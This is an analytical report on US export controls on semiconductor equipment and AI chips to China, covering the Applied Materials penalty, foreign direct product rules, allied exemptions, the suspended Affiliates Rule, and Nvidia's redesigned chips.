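Moving production abroad works as a loophole only if the company actually makes the tool there, a condition Applied Materials misjudged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the company built the main modules of its ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sold them to SMIC when no licence was required. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on customers such as SMIC, it began planning what it called a "dual-build"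 process. Workers would start the modules in Gloucester and send them, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test them, then ship them to China.

On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence for certain sales to SMIC. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Applied asked for licences, but it also sped up the Korean plan because it feared SMIC would turn to foreign competitors during the wait. Between March 2021 and June 2022 Applied sent SMIC equipment for 54 implanters from Korea. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, which brought the total value to about $126 million.

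Applied's trade staff had concluded that the Korean work "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. Applied had begun production in the United States to fill SMIC's orders, and it had sent nearly all the other parts from Gloucester too. The equipment therefore remained American, so the de minimis rule, which covers only foreign-made goods, did not apply.

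Applied admitted the conduct and in 2026 agreed to pay $252.5 million. BIS says this sum, twice the value of the shipments, is the most the law allows. The company must also complete two audits. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, BIS can activate a three-year ban on its exports.

The case is a violation rather than a loophole, because the existing rule already required a licence. But Applied shipped part of each machine legally. Each implanter needed an outer enclosure and a factory interface, which provides automation and safety features. Applied's suppliers or plants in Asia made these parts, and the company shipped them from Singapore straight to SMIC. BIS agreed that they were outside the EAR. If Applied had also built the modules in Asia, mostly from parts bought there, BIS would have had a much weaker case. The order sets no minimum share of foreign parts, so companies still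 have to judge when a tool becomes foreign-made.

### What triggers the two December 2024 rules

BIS's new FDPRs made a tool's place of manufacture much less important. The equipment rule covers a short list of advanced tools in ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002. It applies when the seller knows the tools are going to China, Macau or another country in a group of 24 that also includes Russia and Iran. According to CSIS, the list includes advanced etching and deposition tools, EUV machines and the better immersion DUV machines.

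The Footnote 5 rule has a longer list, which includes tools for older chips, tools that can make both older and advanced chips, and some specially designed parts. The rule applies if the seller knows that a Footnote 5 organisation is a party to the deal, or that the goods will go into equipment that such an organisation makes, buys or orders. Nine of the sixteen designated organisations were new to the Entity List and seven were already on it, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024).

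Both rules also require a link between the tool and American technology, and any one of three links is enough. The first two, which are also in the general FDPR, are through the technology behind the tool and through the equipment in the plant that made it. The third is that the tool contains something, such as a chip, from a foreign plant whose essential equipment is the product of US technology.

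The link through a chip has by far the widest reach. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that companies can presume every chip was made with at least one qualifying American tool. Even one chip on a tool's control board is therefore a red flag that the seller has to resolve before shipping. BIS counts assembly, packaging and testing as part of making a chip, so a seller would have to trace the chip through several factories to rebut the presumption.

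A chip made inside the United States does not create this link, because the rule refers to plants abroad. BIS covered that case by setting a 0% de minimis threshold for the same tools if they contain certain US-origin chips. CSIS thought the two FDPRs could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including a Chinese tool with only Chinese chips, but it did not expect US officials to enforce them against Chinese companies in China. The companies likely to comply are American and allied ones, which risk heavy penalties.

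BIS still allowed some sales. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the new FDPRs. A tool already in a Chinese warehouse by then could still go to the fab that had ordered it, because BIS does not treat that move as a new transfer. BIS also said it would normally review an application to supply a Footnote 5 fab case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a foreign tool not subject to the licence requirement did the same job. An American company can therefore cite an exempt Japanese competitor as a reason to approve its own sale.

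The rules also do not cover some sales by foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A subsidiary's factory in Malaysia can still make an etching tool that is not on the short list of advanced tools and sell it to a fab that has no Footnote 5 designation. Unless the tool contains enough controlled US content, the sale may be outside the EAR even if the fab is on the Entity List.

### What shipments from Singapore and Malaysia show

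Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift* (2026) used Chinese customs data to trace imports of chipmaking equipment in 2025, the first full year under the new rules.

| Shipped to China from | Value in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | Up more than 17% |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | More than doubled |
| United States | About $2 billion | Down more than 34% |

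These changes imply that imports from Singapore and Malaysia together rose by about $2.5 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by about $1 billion. The increase was more than twice the decrease, so American companies cannot simply have redirected their existing US shipments.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. That is far more than the customs figures for all three countries combined:

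$5.7 billion + $3.4 billion + $2 billion = $11.1 billion

Shipments from other countries, servicing, and financial years that do not match the calendar year probably explain part of the difference. The comparison still shows that direct shipments from the United States are a poor measure of what American toolmakers sell to China.

The data cannot prove that companies are evading the controls. Customs totals show where shipments came from, but not the brand, the buyer or any licence. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, attributed the growth mainly to American toolmakers building factories in the region to serve customers outside the United States. The Business Times' *Chips still king of Singapore exports amid non-tech upswing in Asia* (2026) reports that Singapore makes one in five pieces of the world's semiconductor equipment, so a tool shipped from there may have been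 made there.

The figures also do not show that the December 2024 rules failed. Chinese fabs could have bought all this equipment legally if it consisted of less advanced tools sold to buyers without a Footnote 5 designation. Testing the rules would require sales figures by tool and by fab, which the companies have but customs data do not include.

### Why the exemptions left a second gap

BIS justified the exemptions by saying that the 33 governments belong to international export control groups and have the legal power to control the important tools themselves. Rhodium Group also saw the exemptions as leverage, because BIS could withdraw them from a country that did not follow the US controls. CSIS noted that South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel, all important to the equipment industry, were not among the 33.

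The exemption depends mainly on where the seller is. For sales to a Footnote 5 fab, the seller's ownership matters as well, as these examples show:

| Foreign-made tool shipped from | Seller's parent company | What needs a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | American | Nearly everything on the Footnote 5 rule's list |
| Malaysia | Japanese or Dutch | Only items in ECCN 3B993 |
| South Korea | South Korean | Only items in ECCN 3B993, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
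| Japan or the Netherlands | Japanese or Dutch | Nothing |

ECCN 3B993 contains many of the tools that can work on both older and advanced chips, including some etching and deposition tools. Outside their home countries, Japanese and Dutch companies therefore face a narrower requirement than American ones, and at home they face none under this rule. A fab that loses its American supplier of etching tools can order from Tokyo Electron in Japan if Japan allows the sale.

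CSIS described the exemption for sales from Japan and the Netherlands as conditional on those countries having equivalent controls. BIS's explanation of the equipment rule describes a broader exemption. Sellers in the 33 listed countries are exempt outright, and a separate exemption covers sellers in any other country with equivalent controls. A listed country needs only the power to impose a control and does not have to use it.

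For advanced tools this matters little, because the Netherlands and Japan have country-wide controls similar to the American ones. The gap is in sales to particular fabs. In December 2024, Rhodium Group expected both governments to tighten their rules soon. Ten months later, the Select Committee on the CCP found that no ally had matched the US restrictions on supplying all tools and services to restricted Chinese companies. The table combines the committee's account of the three systems with McGuire's, as of late 2025.

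| Subject | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tools | Licence for any buyer in China for more than three dozen kinds of advanced tool | Similar controls on advanced tools, plus licences for older immersion machines | Similar controls on advanced tools, including immersion lithography |
| Listed fabs | Licence for all goods subject to the EAR, and for many foreign-made tools if the fab has a Footnote 5 designation | Limits on specified tools for some buyers, but no match for the US Entity List | Limits on specified tools for some buyers, but no match for the US Entity List |
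| Servicing | US persons need a licence to service advanced fabs | Few limits | Few limits |
| Components | Controls on parts for advanced tools, parts for Chinese toolmaking and sales to listed companies | Controls on parts specially designed for tools restricted to all of China | Controls on parts specially designed for tools restricted to all of China |

### The Select Committee's investigation

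The best evidence on the size of the allied gap comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 7 October 2025. During an 11-month investigation, the committee obtained sales data from all five large toolmakers for the 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. Staff also studied Chinese corporate records and public sources, and showed each company a summary of the relevant findings.

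The committee did not look for illegal activity or accuse any company of breaking US, Dutch or Japanese law. All five companies told the committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. The sales it counted were lawful as far as anyone has established, but it did not check each one and relied on the companies' own numbers.

The $38 billion that Chinese customers spent with the five companies in 2024 was 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' revenue rose by 56%, to 39%. Together these numbers imply that the share was about 25% in 2022, and that total revenue grew by only about 6%:

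1.66 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 1.06

Sales to the rest of the world must therefore have fallen by roughly $9 billion. China was buying heavily while other customers were cutting back, which helps explain why toolmakers have resisted wider controls. State-owned enterprises provided 69% of the revenue from China in 2024.

The committee counted sales to "restricted" companies to see who supplied the most sensitive customers. A restricted company was any Chinese company on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, or a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, or a known affiliate of one. Of the three lists, only the Entity List requires a licence for exports, so American companies could still sell to some restricted companies.

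Sales to companies that were already restricted at the time developed very differently on the two sides. The three American toolmakers' sales fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales more than tripled. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion to these buyers and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The American figure for 2022 works out as:

$786 million ÷ 0.44 ≈ $1.8 billion

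The American companies thus lost about $1 billion a year in sales to these buyers, while the two allied companies gained at least $2.8 billion. On this measure, restricted Chinese companies bought more foreign equipment in 2024 than before, despite the American controls.

Some of the increase in allied sales comes from changes in the lists. The United States added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so an identical order from YMTC would count as an unrestricted sale in 2022 and a restricted one in 2023. This cannot explain why allied sales rose while American sales fell, because the same change would also have raised the American total. Most of ASML's sales did not replace American tools, since no American company makes comparable lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is better evidence of replacement, because the company competes directly with Applied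 Materials and Lam.

Revenue figures for 2024 also support the view that listing a company restrains American sellers. Two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their revenue that year from companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025, but only 2% from companies that were already restricted at the time of sale. ASML and Tokyo Electron earned a similar share, 19%, from companies restricted by February 2025, but 9% from those already restricted at the time of sale.

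BIS allowed some of the remaining American trade. When it added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment needed solely for chips at 10 nanometres or below. From 2021 to 2024 one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates, and BIS approved 110 and refused 22. Another had applied for 66 by September 2024, and BIS approved 39 and refused five. The rest were pending or returned. The committee thought the approved tools were very likely not advanced.

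The 56% fall came before the December 2024 rules, so the committee's figures do not show whether American sales slowed afterwards. McGuire's figures for the three months after the rules suggest they did. The committee's early 2025 data show a dip in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies. Neither company had to stop supplying the newly listed fabs, so the dip may reflect caution about future US action. The committee also considered that the companies might have been adjusting to the listings or delaying sales until later in the year, but did not have enough data to decide.

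### What the committee wanted changed

The committee's nine recommendations included using incentives and pressure to align Dutch and Japanese controls with US ones, and making limits on ASML and Tokyo Electron part of any trade deals with the European Union and Japan. If diplomacy failed, the committee wanted BIS to apply FDPRs to allied tools, both for a much wider country-wide ban and for all sales to restricted companies. It also wanted BIS to list logic chipmakers working at 45 nanometres or below, instead of the current 16/14 nanometres.

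Several proposals were meant to stop companies from diverting tools that remained legal to sell. Toolmakers could sell only to the final user and would have to inspect fabs regularly, notify BIS of exports and install location trackers in suitable machines. Other recommendations would restrict components, bar fabs from using Chinese tools alongside American or allied ones, and give BIS more staff and money. The committee also asked Congress to reward whistleblowers and to support toolmakers at home and in allied countries.

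It argued that toolmakers could afford to lose Chinese sales because chipmakers would build the same factories elsewhere. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had said that excluding China from growth might cause "a temporary hiccup" but would not greatly change the outlook for 2030. That is plausible over several years, but the fall in sales outside China between 2022 and 2024 shows that other customers do not always make up the difference quickly.

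The committee also predicted that China's advanced chip production would "grind to a halt" without the five companies' equipment. That overstates the effect of a ban on new sales alone, since fabs would keep the tools they already had.

The executive branch could end the exemptions without Congress, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created them by regulation. The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips describes no such change. Members of Congress have tried to require one through the MATCH Act, which the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

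## Unlisted affiliates of listed firms, and foreign-owned fabs in China

Until September 2025, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List could keep buying American tools through a subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not listed. Another gap was that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had standing permission to bring American tools into their fabs in China without individual licences.

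BIS called both gaps loopholes and moved to close them within about a month of each other in 2025. It suspended the rule on subsidiaries after six weeks, as part of a trade truce with China. It withdrew the standing permissions, but then gave the three companies annual approvals.

### How a listed company could buy through an unlisted one

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to decide whether a listing covered a related company by asking whether that company was "legally distinct" from the listed one, according to its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A listing covered a branch in the same country, even one with a different name, because a branch is legally part of the company. It did not cover a legally distinct subsidiary unless BIS listed that subsidiary too. BIS kept issuing rules to add such subsidiaries, but listed companies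 could create more.

Shortly before BIS changed the test, The Wire China, a business news site, traced SMIC's subsidiaries. BIS had listed SMIC and ten subsidiaries in December 2020 and added two more in 2024, but several of the largest were still unlisted. SMIC had set up one of these, with registered capital of $5 billion, a few days before BIS listed it, and two others, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, afterward.

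A listed fab may also benefit from an unlisted fab next door. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, used satellite photographs and corporate records to look for such pairs. They described two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. BIS had listed the building that made advanced chips. The other could import tools for older chips, although the track made the two effectively one fab. In December 2024, five weeks after the article, BIS warned exporters to investigate such connections, but the warning does not ban the sale.

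Patel and colleagues gave two other examples in which no bridge connected the neighbouring sites. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up working with gallium nitride, a material for power electronics, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. In Shenzhen, the unlisted Pensun had a new fab beside one of SMIC's. Patel and colleagues argued that Pengjin could import nearly every tool needed for 7-nanometre chips and that nobody should expect it to keep the tools for its own use.

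The evidence shows that Pengjin had the opportunity to pass tools to PXW, but not that it did so. If Pengjin bought an etching tool for its own work and told the seller the truth, the sale could be lawful, but then passing the tool to PXW without a licence would be a violation. The loophole is in the initial sale, because the exporter can deliver the tool close to a listed fab and has little chance of seeing what happens to it afterwards.

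Patel and colleagues estimated that the network of fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, up 27% in a year, with more than half going to American companies. That would have made the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. The figure covers the whole network, so it does not measure how much equipment Huawei obtained through unlisted companies.

A year later, McGuire gave the House subcommittee a list of Chinese chip companies that were still missing from the Entity List. Under Huawei he named Jing Peng Hi-Tech, Dongguan Guangmao and Wuhan CXT, and said that such fabs often stood across the street from listed ones. Jing Peng may be the company that Patel and colleagues call Pengjin, since the names and locations are similar. McGuire also named new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. SMIC publicly describes them as 28-nanometre projects,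 but McGuire said there was evidence of work on much more advanced chips, though he did not present it in his testimony.

Listing a company does not always stop sales to it. According to McGuire, four listed SMIC subsidiaries and XMC, a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC, have looser licensing terms than their parents and continue to receive equipment.

### The 50% ownership test

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, automatically extending Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions. The rule also covered companies owned by organisations on BIS's list of military end users or by certain people and firms under Treasury sanctions.

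The stakes of different listed owners add up. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of an unlisted company and another owns 15%:

35% + 15% = 50%

The unlisted company is therefore restricted, although neither listed owner controls it alone. If the two owners are subject to different licensing terms, the company is subject to the stricter terms, even if those apply to the owner with the smaller stake.

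Restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. Suppose that the company in the example owns half of another firm. The listed companies' economic interest in that firm is only a quarter:

50% × 50% = 25%

The firm is still restricted because a restricted company owns half of it. The rule applies to each ownership link separately and does not multiply the percentages.

This difference matters for UNIC Capital, an investment firm that helps to finance China's chip industry. SMIC owns 49.5% of UNIC, just under the threshold. Another large shareholder is the chip company Tsinghua Unigroup, in which Wise Road Capital, a listed investment firm, has a 12.6% stake. Writing before BIS published the rule, The Wire China multiplied the percentages along this chain, which gave Wise Road an indirect interest of about 6.2% in UNIC:

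49.5% + 6.2% = 55.7%

Under BIS's final text, however, Unigroup's shares in UNIC appear not to count, because Wise Road's stake is far too small to make Unigroup a restricted company. Unless UNIC has other listed owners, its listed ownership would stay at 49.5% and it would escape the automatic restriction.

BIS still made a significant minority stake a red flag, along with other ties such as shared board members, and made exporters responsible for tracing ownership. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but cannot find out how much, it must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception. BIS can penalise an exporter for an unlicensed sale to a restricted affiliate even if the exporter did not know who owned the affiliate.

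Some former officials thought this went too far. Thea Kendler, who ran BIS's licensing side under President Biden, told The Wire China that the government was leaving industry to do work it was not ready for. Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement, had said in May 2025 that one division of a company may pose a security risk while another does not. SMIC, for example, wholly owns two private schools in Beijing and Shanghai, which the rule could treat like its fabs. BIS said in the rule that companies already made the same ownership checks for Treasury sanctions, and it let affiliates ask for an exclusion.

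### How many companies the rule covered

The research company WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List. The count includes entities that have closed or lost their registration, and it covers aerospace, defence and other industries as well as chips. WireScreen sells ownership data to companies that have to comply with such rules, so it has an interest in a high count.

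The Wire China, WireScreen's sister company, found more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries of Huawei and SMIC that the rule could affect. This count is a better measure of how much the rule matters for chipmaking, though it leaves out YMTC and other listed chip companies.

*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2025) estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce the number of licence applications by only 245. Many of the 20,000 entities probably buy nothing from the United States, and exporters might have stopped selling to others rather than apply for licences that BIS would probably refuse.

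### Which unlisted fabs the rule would cover

The Affiliates Rule depends on who owns a fab, not on who runs it or whom it works for. The table applies the 50% test to the companies on McGuire's list, as things stood in November 2025.

| Group | Unlisted companies | Would the rule cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | New fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin | Yes, if SMIC and other listed companies own at least half |
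| Huawei | Jing Peng Hi-Tech, Dongguan Guangmao, Wuhan CXT | Only if listed companies own at least half; working with Huawei is not enough |
| YMTC | Subsidiaries and companies that buy for it | Majority-owned subsidiaries, but not independent intermediaries |
| ICRD, a listed research centre | GTX Semiconductor, which McGuire says exists to get round ICRD's restrictions | Only if ICRD and other listed companies own at least half |
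| CXMT, a memory maker | Fabs in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai | Not through CXMT, because CXMT itself is not listed |
| Huali, a logic chipmaker | Fabs in Shanghai and Chengdu | Not through Huali, because Huali itself is not listed |

The rule would work best against SMIC's ordinary subsidiaries. It would work less well against a fab that a city government funds and Huawei helps run, because Huawei might own few or none of the shares. Such arrangements are plausible, since Patel and colleagues describe Huawei's network as state-backed.

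One proposed alternative is for BIS to update the Entity List every month and check what stands near each listed fab. Its proponents also thought BIS should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable because it cannot control what happens to a tool after delivery, a view that supports a country-wide control.

The Affiliates Rule also extended the foreign direct product rules to affiliates, so a half-owned subsidiary of a Footnote 5 fab would face the same restrictions as its owner. But the exemptions for allied countries remained, so US rules still let a Japanese toolmaker supply an unlisted SMIC subsidiary from Japan.

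### The exchange for China's rare earths

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publicly acknowledged the gap on the day it issued the rule to close it, writing in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that the rule "closes a significant loophole". According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a congressional report of January 2024 had already noted that policymakers and experts saw a 50% rule as an effective way to stop companies getting round the list. BIS acted about twenty months after that report, under a different president.

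China's commerce ministry immediately called the rule "extremely egregious" and urged Washington to withdraw it, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule*. In October China announced much broader export controls of its own on rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers need some of them for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

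The October measures added five rare earths to China's control list, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. For the first time, China also claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chipmaking tools that contain American technology. A company in a third country could therefore need Beijing's permission to sell its own product.

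The timing suggests that China was responding to the Affiliates Rule, but China had other reasons too. It had begun restricting seven other rare earths in April 2025, months before the rule existed. It may have planned the October expansion to prepare for the coming summit, whatever BIS did.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend both sets of measures for a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule "in return for the suspension" of China's rare-earth licensing system, Reuters reported. China kept its leverage because the pause applied only to its October measures. Exporters still needed a licence for each sale of the seven metals China had restricted in April, including dysprosium and terbium, which are important for high-performance magnets.

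BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, after it had been in force for 42 days. The rule had never applied in full, because BIS had given companies a temporary licence for certain sales to affiliates, and that licence still had more than two weeks left when the suspension began.

The suspension restored the old "legally distinct" test. An American company could again sell to an unlisted SMIC subsidiary without the licence it would need for SMIC, as long as no item or end-use control applied. BIS also suspended the new red flag for minority ownership.

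Nazak Nikakhtar, who served at Commerce in Trump's first term, told Reuters that Chinese companies might use the year-long pause to reorganise their shareholdings. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the White House under Biden, thought the delay could greatly reduce the rule's security benefits.

The 50% threshold makes such a reorganisation fairly simple. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a fab and sells an 11% stake in it to a friendly local investment fund. The company is left with 49%, and unless other listed companies own shares, the rule will not apply automatically to the fab when it comes back into force. The listed company may keep the same influence over the fab through the fund, its board members or a supply contract. There is no public count of companies that have done this.

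Dan Fisher-Owens, a trade lawyer, expected some American exporters to stay cautious because BIS could bring the rule back if the talks went badly. The rule may have discouraged some sales even while suspended. Exporters would have the strongest reason to hold back on large orders that take months to deliver, since a tool they agreed to sell during the pause might need a licence by the time it was ready.

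### What happened when the suspension was due to end

BIS had written the suspension so that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026, but officials acted to keep it out of force.

Bessent announced on 23 September that the US and China would extend their trade truce to 10 January 2027. He had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. Bessent said they were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), but he did not promise one by the new deadline.

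BIS filed the extension on 5 November, and it took effect four days later. The notice contains no reason for the delay and no finding that subsidiaries had become less of a risk. BIS had received public comments on the original rule but said it would consider them in later rulemakings. On 9 November China extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls to the same date (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). China also extended its suspension of some tariffs, port fees and measures against American companies, according to Ma's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

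Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in early December. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule should return after 10 January 2027, fourteen months after BIS suspended it.

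Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in September 2025 that the House was ready to write the rule into law, according to Paul, Weiss. A statute would be harder to give up in negotiations, because BIS could not suspend it unless Congress had given it that power.

### The standing authorisations for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

The end-use control on advanced chipmaking applies to any advanced fab in China, whoever owns it, and foreign companies run several. Samsung makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, where it bought a fab from Intel. TSMC makes 28- and 16-nanometre logic chips in Nanjing. These fabs need a steady supply of American tools and spare parts to keep working.

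When BIS introduced the October 2022 controls, it gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC temporary permission to continue. It then moved them to the validated end-user programme, an older scheme for buyers it had checked in advance. BIS widened the Samsung and SK Hynix authorisations in October 2023 and gave TSMC's Nanjing fab one in 2024.

An authorisation names the approved fab and the goods it may receive. If Samsung's authorisation covered an American deposition tool, Applied Materials or Lam could ship it to the Xi'an fab without applying to BIS for a licence. Samsung had to keep records and let the US government check how it used the equipment. The authorisation had no end date, so Samsung could plan several years of investment around it.

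On 29 August 2025, exactly a month before the Affiliates Rule, BIS announced it would withdraw the authorisations for the Samsung and SK Hynix fabs. A few days later, TSMC said it would lose its authorisation too. All these authorisations ended on 31 December 2025. NTD's *US Closing Loophole in Exports to Blacklisted Companies* later described the change as closing another loophole, because foreign companies would now need a licence.

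BIS gave fairness to American companies as a main reason. It said a handful of foreign chipmakers had been able to send American equipment and technology to China without a licence, while no American-owned fab there had the same privilege. It also said it intended to approve licences to keep existing fabs running, but not licences to add capacity or upgrade their technology.

"Loophole" is a loose description of these authorisations, because BIS created them deliberately, named the beneficiaries and chose the goods. A sale to Samsung's fab would defeat the aim of the controls if Samsung's technology or equipment reached Chinese chipmakers, or if the aim was to stop all advanced production in China. BIS did not accuse the companies of diverting anything. The stronger argument for withdrawing the authorisations was that China could benefit from having a large advanced industry within its borders,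 for example through trained engineers and possible access to the factories in a crisis.

Withdrawal also carried risks for the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the world's three largest memory makers, and a fab that cannot replace worn parts soon loses output. A shortage would raise prices for computer and phone makers everywhere and could help Chinese memory makers such as CXMT and YMTC win customers.

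BIS avoided that result by replacing the open-ended authorisations with annual approvals. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix had received approval to bring tools into their Chinese fabs during 2026. TSMC announced a similar licence for Nanjing on 1 January. The fabs could keep operating, and the companies did not need a separate licence for every shipment.

BIS can now refuse a new production line or a more advanced generation of equipment when it reviews the next year's approval, without having to withdraw anything. This seriously limits chipmakers, because a fab takes years to pay for itself and falls behind if it cannot upgrade. The limit may help explain why Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly testing Chinese tools by August 2026.

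### Why one measure lasted longer than the other

The withdrawal of the authorisations took effect two months after the truce, so the truce did not undo it. Formally, the withdrawal remains fully in force, while the Affiliates Rule has been out of force for nearly all the time since BIS issued it. The practical difference is smaller, because the foreign-owned fabs still receive American tools under the annual approvals, much as SMIC's unlisted subsidiaries can during the suspension.

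China's leverage is the best explanation for the different outcomes. The Affiliates Rule hit Chinese companies in many industries, and China could respond with controls on metals that American manufacturers could not quickly buy elsewhere. Bessent's account leaves little doubt that the administration suspended the rule for a year to get China to suspend those controls. The withdrawn authorisations belonged to South Korean and Taiwanese companies, whose governments could object but depend on the United States for security and were less able to threaten it.

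BIS could also soften the withdrawal without reversing it. The withdrawal affected only three companies and a few fabs, so BIS could approve a year's supplies for each and still refuse expansion. The Affiliates Rule covered thousands of companies with different owners and products, and China wanted relief for all of them. Individual licences would have been slow, and many applications would have faced a presumption of denial, so suspending the whole rule was the simpler concession.

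The foreign chipmakers' 2026 approvals expire on 31 December, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends ten days later.

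## AI chips obtained through overseas offices, contract manufacturers and remote access

Chinese companies can get AI chips without relying on Chinese fabs. Since October 2022 they have bought American chips redesigned to avoid the controls, bought restricted chips through offices abroad, ordered chips from a foreign manufacturer through another company, and rented chips in foreign data centres. BIS has issued a rule or guidance on each of these methods.

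### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The October 2022 rules restricted a chip if it reached two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. To measure processing power, BIS multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. BIS later named this measure "total processing performance" (TPP). The threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which put it just over:

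312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 also reached the second threshold, a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept the A800 below it by slowing the link to 400 gigabytes a second, although the chip still scored 4,992 for processing power. The H800 also stayed below the threshold because of a slower link, and it had about three times the A800's processing power.

Link speed matters most in training large models, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly make up for a slow link by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s.

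On 17 October 2023 BIS announced that it would drop the link-speed threshold. A score of 4,800 would be enough to restrict a chip, which covered both the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a test of processing power per square millimetre, so that companies could not avoid the control by combining many smaller chips. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023, about a year after Nvidia launched the A800.

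Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new thresholds. It scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for less powerful chips of similar density. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence for the H20.

The government has since relaxed its policy on some chips, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case. The H200 has the same processing power as the banned H800, but a faster link and more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that these sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without weakening China's effort to develop its own chips.

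### Buying through an office outside China

The October 2023 rule also required a licence to send advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Malaysian subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Tencent therefore needed the same permission as Tencent. The requirement does not depend on the Entity List, so the later suspension of the Affiliates Rule did not affect it.

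In January 2025 BIS's AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6, merging it into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but left unclear whether it would still enforce the older one, which was now part of the same paragraph.

An anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that the administration had left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced AI chips. On Sunday 31 May, BIS responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said it had been asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for companies with Chinese parents, and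 that "the answer is yes". It reasoned that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never suspended this requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule.

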